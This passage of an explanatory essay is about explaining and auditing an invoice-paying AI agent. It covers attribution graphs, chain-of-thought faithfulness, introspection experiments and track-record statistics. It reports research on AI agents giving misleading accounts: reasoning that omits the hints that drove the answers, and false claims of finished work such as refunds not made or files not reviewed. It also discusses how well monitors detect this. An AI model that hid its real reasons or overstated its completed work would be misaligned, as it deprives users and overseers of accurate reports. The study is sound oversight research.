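A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each position. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. The method deals with this in six steps:

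1. The researchers train a second network to imitate the neuron blocks using "features", units that are mostly inactive and that often correspond to something people can name, such as "a number ending in 6". Training penalises both inaccurate imitation and having too many features active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features.
2. They replace the neuron blocks with these features. For a smaller test model, the result chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.
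3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add corrections for the remaining errors and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model produced. The output now matches the original exactly.
4. They draw a graph with a node for each active feature, each piece of the prompt, each error correction and each candidate output. The strength of the link from feature s to feature t is a_s × w_(s→t), where a_s is how active s is and w_(s→t) is the weight connecting them. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links.
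5. They remove the nodes that contribute least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check whether the rest of the model and its answer change as the graph predicts.

The sixth step is essential because the exact match in the third step doesn't show that the two models work the same way. The graph describes the substitute, so it is a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there.

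### How a model added 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=", the graph showed several paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 92. Another dealt only with the last digits and included a "lookup-table" feature, which responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95.

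The researchers tested this by reversing the activity of the features for the final 6. This disrupted the path for the last digit but not the path for the rough size, and the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they did the same to the final 9, the model answered 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment is stronger evidence for the division into two kinds of path than for any detailed account of either.

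Anthropic's researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. The reply is plausible because the school method gives 95, but it doesn't describe the mechanism the researchers found. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

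This example involved only one sum, and the model had to answer in a single word. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, called a chain of thought, the written steps may contribute to the answer. Still, the example shows that a model can answer correctly and give a sensible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the answer.

### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. The most serious one for an invoice agent is that the method fixes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved from one place in the text to another, but not why the model attended to that information. In one example, the model correctly picks answer (B), 1945, when asked when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that it answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. Similarly,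 in an investigation of invoice 5120, the graph might show that the total of 1,900 euros came from order 971 without explaining why the agent attended to that order.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs. This addresses the right problem, but the other limits remain.

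One limit is that the features don't capture everything. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error in imitating the neuron blocks was about 22 per cent, which appears in the graph as error nodes that nobody can interpret. For a malware request in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features by default. If the agent paid an invoice because something suppressed its usual caution, the suppressed features would be missing from the graph.

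Even after the fifth step, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, and people have to label them. The researchers made many mistakes when they labelled the addition features from examples of text. They could correct these only because they could check each feature on every possible sum, which is impossible for a feature that seems to mean "suspicious supplier".

Their tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off in the original model, which is fairly good. When they disturbed the original and the substitute in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over further layers. In the case studies, they usually tried each intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the graphs look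 somewhat better than they are.

### Other accounts of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix using what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) describes an addition module in layer 18 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The module represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. To add 6 and 8, it computes that the sum has remainder 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. Llama uses the same module for dates. When asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds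 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

Goodfire's researchers tested this by changing the positions on the circles, and the model named a different month. To get this result, they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size. They call their account compelling but incomplete.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict with the one for Claude. The circle for division by 10 does much the same job as the path for last digits, and Ameisen and colleagues think their features show high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method. But they acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Different choices of basic unit can give different descriptions of the same process, each passing some tests. So the company's engineers can't look up a single mechanism behind a payment, even with full access to the model.

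Building an attribution graph requires the model's internal weights, which most vendors of leading models don't release. For some open models, engineers can use *circuit-tracer*, a free tool that computes the graphs and lets them test interventions, if someone has trained the features. Each graph covers a single token, and a run that ends in one payment contains hundreds or thousands of tokens. After a costly mistake, an investigator might study the token at which the agent chose "pay", but no company could do this for 400 invoices a day.

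### Choosing a method

A company that wants to know why its agent held or paid an invoice can therefore choose among these:

| Method | What it supplies | How people can test it | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | The agent's inputs, steps and results | Compare it with independent records, such as the bank's | Which input mattered, or why |
| Feature attribution | A share of the score for each feature, relative to a baseline | Randomise the model; change inputs and compare | A reliable prediction of what happens if one feature changes |
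| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have altered the decision | Enter the changed input and run the model | The mechanism, or a single best explanation |
| Readable model | The full rule for every case | Ask people to predict its decisions | A way to read free text or plan open-ended work |
| Attribution graph | A partial, testable hypothesis about the internal steps behind one token | Suppress features in the original model | A complete account, or routine explanations of whole runs |

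## The agent's own account of its reasons

Attribution graphs require a model's weights, and counterfactual tests require many runs. Asking the agent why it held an invoice is much easier, and an agent built on a language model will nearly always answer. Without being asked, it may also write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it acts, and it usually reports what it has done when it stops.

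A company can treat an agent's account of its actions as an investigator treats a witness's statement, by looking for evidence that would confirm or refute it. Engineers can test a chain of thought by changing something in the input and seeing whether the reasoning mentions the change. They can test a stated reason by removing it and seeing whether the decision changes. If the agent reports that it has finished a task, they can check the result directly, for example by looking at the bank account to confirm a payment.

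### Reasoning written before acting

Even when a chain of thought contributes to a decision, it may leave out other influences. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave models a prompt with added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. A model answers a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A when given the hint, the hint presumably caused the switch, and researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet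 and DeepSeek-R1, and that disclosure rates were as low as 25 per cent for some types of hint.

An earlier test found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints behind its answers 39 per cent of the time. When *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test, the rate was 74.8 per cent, probably because the hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgement was broader. The model may also have been updated. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the marking scheme as well as the model. Even at the higher rate, about one in four hint-driven answers did not mention the hint.

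It also matters whether people read an agent's reasoning or only its final answer. Young examined 10,506 answers in which 12 open models had followed a misleading hint, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Models varied widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 final answers mentioned the hint, although 93 per cent of its chains of thought did. A company that stores only the agent's closing explanation would therefore lose much of the evidence. The word search is crude, though, because it would count a model as acknowledging the hint even if the model wrote "the metadata is irrelevant" and then followed the metadata.

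METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, argues that these tests make chains of thought look less useful than they are. A model can use a simple clue such as "the professor says A" without needing to write anything about it. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which had to be worked out, such as a sum or a brainteaser hidden in an email. It attached them to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, so a model that then got a problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

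METR also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is false, so the reasoning fails a strict test, but it passes METR's because it includes every step of the calculation. Among 21,272 runs with clues too hard to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A second model, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where a model had used the clue. It wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the honest solutions.

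This is good evidence that complicated reasoning tends to appear in what a model writes. It gives some support to Wijk and colleagues' account of the Hugging Face attack, since the agents' long deliberations about the scorer are the kind of thinking that models need to write down. The detection rate is harder to apply to invoices, where a two-line justification for payment looks normal. It stayed at 99 per cent on average even for simple clues, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without working. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models follow the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

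The old note that linked a supplier with order 971 resembles the professor's opinion, because the agent could follow it without mentioning it. A mention of the note in the chain of thought is a useful lead, but the note may have caused the error even without one. A decision that requires converting currencies and deducting two credit notes is more like the brainteaser, so missing steps there should worry the company.

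Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, at fairly low rates. Asking a model to check its own reasoning may not help much. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own answers in a separate session, it flagged an illogical step in all 13 where people had confirmed one, but also in 40 of the 56 where they had not.

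These results can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls it a core research goal to keep chains of thought useful for monitoring, but OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in that usefulness compared with earlier models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. If a vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent, the company using the agent has to repeat any test of how much the agent's written reasoning reveals.

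### Answers to the question "why?"

An explanation the agent gives afterwards can't have contributed to the decision. The model may reread the record of the run and write the most plausible reason for what it finds there, as Claude seems to have done when it described the school method of addition.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Sometimes people didn't know that something had influenced them, and sometimes they knew about both the influence and their response but didn't know that one had caused the other. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their responses using general beliefs about what usually causes them, so their explanations tend to be right when the real cause is also the obvious one.

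*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts this view with Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports are a rich source of data when combined with other data. Psychologists have also tended to trust what people say while solving a problem more than what they say when asked later, which is a reason to prefer an agent's chain of thought to its later answers.

If Nisbett and Wilson's account also fits language models, the agent will usually explain ordinary decisions correctly. A wrong amount is the obvious reason to hold an invoice, and most of the time it will be the real one. The agent's explanations will be least reliable for strange decisions, such as a hold caused by a comma in the supplier's address, and those are the decisions the company most needs explained.

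Models might still have some access to their own processing that an outside reader lacks. To test this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity for a prompt in capital letters, subtracted the activity for a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's processing during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". In the example he gives, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected it with shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer.

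At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey calls failures the norm and warns that the models may have invented the rest of what they said about the experience. In another experiment, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model was consulting its earlier internal state, not just rereading the text.

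Later studies broadly confirm the ability but show that it is limited. Macar and colleagues found in 2026 that open models detect injected concepts at modest rates and without false alarms, and that models acquire this ability in the later stages of training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed only the hidden state and not the visible text, so a correct report couldn't come from reading the text. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models may notice an injection but often make up what was injected.

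No model in these experiments was asked why it made a decision. A model that detects a concept is reporting a state, while "I held the invoice because the amount was wrong" is a claim that one thing caused another. A model could be good at reporting its states but poor at identifying what caused its decisions.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, address this question more directly. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a pattern of internal activity affects, on average over many texts, the chance that the model will say that word now or later. They used this to split the activity that represents a concept into a part the model can readily put into words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance.

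They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped only the reportable part for another sport's, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped the rest instead, this happened in 5 per cent.

Another experiment shows how a report and a decision can use the same information by different routes. The researchers gave the model a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the reportable part of its activity. An intervention that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, a number appeared in that part, and the same intervention changed the answer from 46 to 65.

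An agent might match invoices to orders in a similarly automatic way. If a clerk then asked about the amount, the agent could give the correct figure, even though its decision hadn't used the figure in that form. Its answer would be accurate about the invoice but wouldn't be good evidence of how the agent made the decision.

Multi-step reasoning did depend on the reportable part. A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" represented "spider" before answering 8, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Such replacements succeeded in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits METR's finding reasonably well, since in both cases models can report more about what they have to work out than about what they do automatically. Gurnee and colleagues consider their method approximate, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond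 to a single token.

### Testing a stated reason

A company can test an agent's stated reason for a decision without access to the model's internals. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for 3,150 euros against an order for 3,000 and asks for payment to a new bank account. The agent withholds payment and says the amount is wrong. Engineers can correct the amount on a copy of the invoice, leave everything else unchanged and see whether a test version of the agent pays.

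As with other counterfactuals, they should repeat both runs. If the agent always holds the original and always pays the corrected copy, the amount caused the hold.

Even then, the answer may be incomplete. Restoring the old bank account in further runs, with and without the correct amount, distinguishes four cases:

| Only the amount corrected | Only the old account restored | Both changed | Why the agent held the invoice | The agent's answer |
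|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Holds | Pays | The amount was enough by itself | Correct |
| Pays | Pays | Pays | It took both problems together | Incomplete |
| Holds | Pays | Pays | The new account was enough by itself | False |
| Holds | Holds | Pays | Each problem was enough by itself | Incomplete |

If the agent pays once the amount is right, the company knows that the amount mattered for this invoice, but not whether it was the whole reason or whether the agent will treat the next invoice the same way. If the agent still holds the invoice, correcting the amount wasn't enough, but the agent's answer is false only in the third case. If the agent holds the invoice even after both changes, the engineers have overlooked a reason or created a new one, for instance because the items no longer add up to the total.

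The agent could also pass by giving the obvious reason every time. One of Lindsey's criteria for introspection is that a description would change if the state it describes were different. The company can test stated reasons the same way, by preparing invoices with the correct amount but a different defect. If the agent holds them and still cites the amount, it is giving a stock answer.

A clerk could also guess the reason for each hold from the invoice and order alone, as a baseline. If the agent's stated reasons pass the test for 45 of 50 held invoices and the clerk's guesses pass for 44, the agent's answers add almost nothing to what the clerk could guess. The sample should include plenty of unusual cases, since both the agent and the clerk will do well on the obvious ones.

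### Reports of finished work

People can usually check an agent's claim that it finished a task more directly than its account of its reasons, and researchers have found many claims of completion to be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with the contents of the database. In one example, the agent announced a refund of $686 that the database did not record. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks.

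Those percentages are shares of the failures, but a customer who hears "your refund has been processed" wants to know how often such a claim is false. The agents completed 1,404 of 1,797 airline tasks and falsely claimed success in about 177 of the rest. If they also claimed success every time they succeeded, about one claim in nine was false.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 recent models to review a set of files and report how they had done it. All the files fitted into the models' working context, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review (52.8 per cent) or didn't mention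 the gap (27.5 per cent). The share of misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen at least part of every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77 per cent, but their admissions were valuable because users could learn from them that the rest still needed checking.

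These rates come from only five deliberately demanding tasks, so they don't apply to agents in general. The best figure for everyday work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. In a separate set of cases, where the agent had conceded after a user challenged its claim, most of the claims overstated success. One agent said it had made sure that a program's database tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction to create them. Users had to send an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

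Developers know about the problem. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores false completion claims in its recent system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests, and that OpenAI lists overclaimed success among its models' misbehaviours. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible, because a grader who sees only a convincing summary will reward it whether or not the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its older model o3, and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48 per cent of their incomplete runs.

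An agent can falsely report success without wanting to look successful. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents in simulated physical environments, found that some reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or may report success by default whenever they stop, and their behaviour doesn't show which. If an agent always reports completion, the company can't use the report to tell success from failure. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared completion in 99 to 100 per cent of runs on altered websites, and between 54 and 85 per cent of those runs had failed.

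In one of these runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return request, received a forged message saying the request had succeeded, and stopped without checking the order's status. Its report agreed with everything in its record but was wrong. The invoice agent could make the same mistake if the bank accepted a payment at two o'clock and rejected it at four.

This limits what a reader of the trace can catch. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra to find claims in a report that the record of the work didn't support, and it scored 93 per cent on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Advani's AI judges had the harder task of telling from the conversation whether the database had changed. They did little better than chance, partly because they took confident closing words as a sign of success. Some of the difference between the two results may also be because the judges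 were older models.

In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the system's state, agents falsely claimed success in only 3 per cent of failures. That is one domain, and Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference. Still, a company has good reason to count an invoice as paid only when the bank's records show the payment. If the airline had relied on its agents' claims, it would have recorded about 1,580 completed tasks instead of 1,404.

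## Feedback: what a track record can establish

Outcome feedback is information, received after an agent produces an output, about whether the output was right. A bank's confirmation that a supplier has been paid is not enough, because it shows that the payment went through but not that the amount was right. An agent's track record is all the outcome feedback that people have collected on it. How much that record proves depends partly on its length and partly on assumptions about the agent, its work and the people who check it.

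### Feedback during the work

Some useful feedback arrives before there is any outcome to judge. In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses the case to argue that automation often causes trouble because it gives people too little feedback, rather than because there is too much automation. Norman suggests that a first officer flying in place of the autopilot would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

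Strictly speaking, the crew had the information, because an autopilot moves the same control wheel the pilots use. In another of Norman's cases, a plane was losing fuel from one side and the autopilot had turned the wheel to compensate, but neither pilot noticed until the second officer mentioned a puzzling fuel reading. In a third case, which involved no automation, a captain failed to answer his first officer's calls during a landing, possibly because he had died of a heart attack. He rarely answered, so the first officer suspected nothing, and the plane crashed.

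The invoice agent could also compensate without anyone noticing. Suppose the average gap between one supplier's invoices and orders rises from 0.1 per cent in January to 0.9 per cent in June, because the supplier is testing how much it can add. Every gap is still within the one per cent limit, so the agent's track record stays perfect. The company would notice the trend only from status feedback, which is information about the state of ongoing work, such as a weekly list of average gaps by supplier. Norman advises against simply adding alarms, because alarms with a single threshold are unreliable and soon become a problem themselves. He admits that designers did not yet know how to present continual feedback well.

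People can also use feedback to change the agent. If clerks mark incorrect payments and the vendor retrains the model on their marks, the agent may well improve, but the company then has to judge a new version with a record of only the old one.

### The success ratio

Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* describes a simple way for software agents to use track records to decide whether to trust one another. An agent divides the number of another agent's successful actions by the total number of actions that agent has performed towards a similar goal, and trusts it only if the result is above a threshold. The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can set it above their average performance. The threshold also has a minimum, because an agent gains nothing by delegating a task if doing so brings more risk and no more benefit than performing the task itself.

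Suppose the company's clerks pay 97 per cent of invoices correctly, so the company sets the threshold at 97 per cent. The invoice agent has made 98 correct payments out of 100, so it passes. But a new agent that has made only one payment, correctly, has a ratio of 100 per cent and passes by a wider margin.

To take account of the length of the record, the company can start with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible success rate is before any results arrive. A uniform prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of a rate p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f, and averaging over all the possible rates gives

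expected success rate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

For 98 successes and 2 failures, this is 99/102, or 97.1 per cent. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which matters a great deal after one payment and hardly at all after a thousand. The same method gives the chance that the agent's true success rate is below the clerks' 97 per cent:

| Correct payments | Success ratio | Expected success rate | Chance that the true rate is below 97% |
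|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 66.7% | 94% |
| 98 of 100 | 98% | 97.1% | 41% |
| 980 of 1,000 | 98% | 97.9% | 3% |

An agent with 98 correct payments out of 100 passes the threshold on either measure, but it could easily be worse than the clerks. If it gets 980 out of 1,000 right, the company can be fairly confident that it is better than they are.

The ratio still gives every failure the same weight. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, point out that a slightly late delivery is poor cooperation rather than a complete betrayal. Paying a supplier 3 euros too much is also a different kind of failure from sending 30,000 euros to a fraudster. The company could count the euros lost instead of the errors, but a few large losses would dominate the result, and a short record may contain none of them.

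A good ratio may also reflect easy work. Durante's *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* quotes Castelfranchi and Falcone's view that trust requires a prediction based on the agent's own qualities, not just on observed frequency. If the purchasing department enters every order perfectly, even a mediocre agent will match invoices well. The company can separate the agent's competence from the ease of the work by giving clerks the same invoices and comparing the results.

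Taddeo's account, which treats the absence of supervision as an effect of trust, has a further difficulty. Taddeo calculates the level of trust from the resources spent, as y = (1 − 2x)³, where x runs from 0 for no resources to 1 for the maximum. If checking every payment counts as 1, a company that checks one in twenty has a trust level of 0.73, and one that checks nothing has the maximum of 1. But much of the record comes from those checks, so once the company stops checking, the ratio stays at its last value however badly the agent performs. Norman later warned that automation is most dangerous when it does most of the job, because supervisors learn to expect that it will work.

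### The rule of three

A company that wants to limit its losses may care less about the expected error rate than about how high the rate could plausibly be. The calculation is simplest when the record contains no errors. If each payment independently has a chance p of being wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen payments are all correct is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

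(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, clerks who check 1,000 payments and find no errors can put the error rate below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This means that an agent with an error rate of 0.3 per cent or more would produce such a clean sample at most about one time in twenty. It doesn't strictly mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 0.3 per cent, although a uniform prior gives almost exactly that answer.

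By the same standard, the company needs about 30,000 checked payments without an error to show that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 wrong. If the agent makes 400 payments a day and clerks check one in twenty, those checks will take 1,500 working days, or about six years.

A single error in the sample raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the company needs about 47,000 checks to support the same claim. With two errors, it needs about 63,000. The clerks also can't restart the count after each error and report only the last run, because an agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong will eventually produce 1,000 correct payments in a row, on average after about 30,000 checks.

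### Extreme reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. Aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, don't consider that limit unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years even if it met the limit. They ask whether anyone could show that software meets it.

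Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of running another 1,000 without failure. To have even odds of running a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

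The uniform prior gives much the same result for payments. After n correct payments, the chance that the next m will all be correct is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 30,000 correct payments, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the next 30,000 will all be correct, and only a 23 per cent chance of getting through a year of 100,000 payments without an error. Even an agent that makes just one error in 10,000 payments will make about ten a year at that volume.

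To be more confident, an observer needs evidence beyond the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources, including the developer's past successes, mathematical proofs about the software, and backup versions written by separate teams. Past success gives limited support. If a vendor's method has worked on all of its last n products, the expected chance that it will work on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so after ten good products the eleventh still has about an 8 per cent chance of falling short. Proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the software, which may not match the world it runs in. Separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

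Combining these sources helps, but Littlewood and Strigini didn't think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude. If the software must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure and the test lasts a thousand hours, the observer essentially has to believe that the software meets the requirement before the test begins. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability by such testing is very difficult.

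Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far longer tests, but people had to worry more about whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results were correct. They also denied ever setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although others often cited them for one. The level of reliability someone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

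Designers can avoid the problem by not depending on extreme reliability. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This restriction led engineers back to separate and redundant safety mechanisms. A bank limit on the size of transfers similarly reduces reliance on the invoice agent.

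All these calculations treat future payments as similar to past ones, and the results can be wrong for several reasons. The agent or its work may have changed, people may not see the outcomes or may misjudge them, and the agent may behave differently when someone is testing it.

### Updates

Suppose clerks have checked 10,000 of the agent's payments without finding an error. The vendor then retrains the agent, and the new version gets 5 of its next 100 payments wrong. The success rate across both versions is still 99.95 per cent, but the new version's rate is only 95 per cent.

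Even a repair can do this kind of damage. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to remove one fault may introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure that results from it. Most updates probably change much less, so ignoring the old record completely would be wasteful. The company could count 10,000 old results as, say, 100 new ones, but that number would be a guess. According to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

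Repeated correction tends to improve software, though more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which engineers repaired the program after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

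Retraining also uses up test cases. If the vendor trains the agent on 200 invoices that clerks have corrected, the agent may learn the answers to those invoices without getting better at reading others. The company should therefore withhold some of its checked invoices from the vendor and use them only for testing.

### New kinds of work

A good record at one task is weak evidence about another, and even the same task can have different results in different places. Littlewood and Strigini mention that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from site to site, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability at one site from its record at another.

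Suppose the invoice agent makes errors in 1 per cent of payments to existing suppliers and 20 per cent of payments to new ones. When one payment in twenty goes to a new supplier, the overall error rate is just under 2 per cent. If the company opens a branch abroad and half its payments go to new suppliers, the rate rises to 10.5 per cent, even though the agent has not changed.

A random sample with no errors would give little warning of problems with new suppliers if few of the payments went to them. If clerks check 1,000 payments and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the overall error rate. If only 50 of those payments went to new suppliers, the upper bound for that group is about 6 per cent. To support the 0.3 per cent bound for both new and existing suppliers, the company needs 1,000 error-free checks in each group.

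The rule also assumes that errors are independent, but errors caused by a misread layout come in batches. If the agent reads one of a supplier's invoices correctly, it will probably read the next 300 in the same layout correctly. So 1,000 correct payments to one supplier are much weaker evidence of how the agent handles suppliers in general than one correct payment to each of 1,000 suppliers.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

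Suppose the agent has processed 1,000 invoices. It paid 900, and 9 of those payments were wrong, an error rate of 1 per cent. It held the other 100, and nobody has checked whether it should have paid them. If half of those holds were wrong, the agent made 59 errors in 1,000 decisions, an overall error rate of 5.9 per cent. Until the company checks the held invoices, it knows only that the overall rate lies between 0.9 per cent, if every hold was right, and 10.9 per cent, if every hold was wrong.

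Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. Their main example was bail, where the court can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the more general point that the data people use to evaluate a new system come from the decisions of the system they want to improve.

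Checking more of the invoice agent's payments won't find the missing errors, because they are among the invoices it held. An agent could achieve a perfect payment record by holding every difficult invoice. This case is easier than bail, because a clerk can examine a held invoice and decide whether the agent should have paid it. If clerks check 30 of the 100 held invoices at random and find that 15 should have been paid, the overall error rate is probably between about 4 and 8 per cent. That range is wide, but it shows that 1 per cent was far too low.

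Some outcomes are missing only because no one has reported them yet. If suppliers take a month to complain, the last month's payments will seem to have fewer errors than earlier ones, and the company may mistake the delay for an improvement. It should compare payments of the same age, for instance by counting only errors reported within 60 days of payment.

### Outcomes that people judge wrongly

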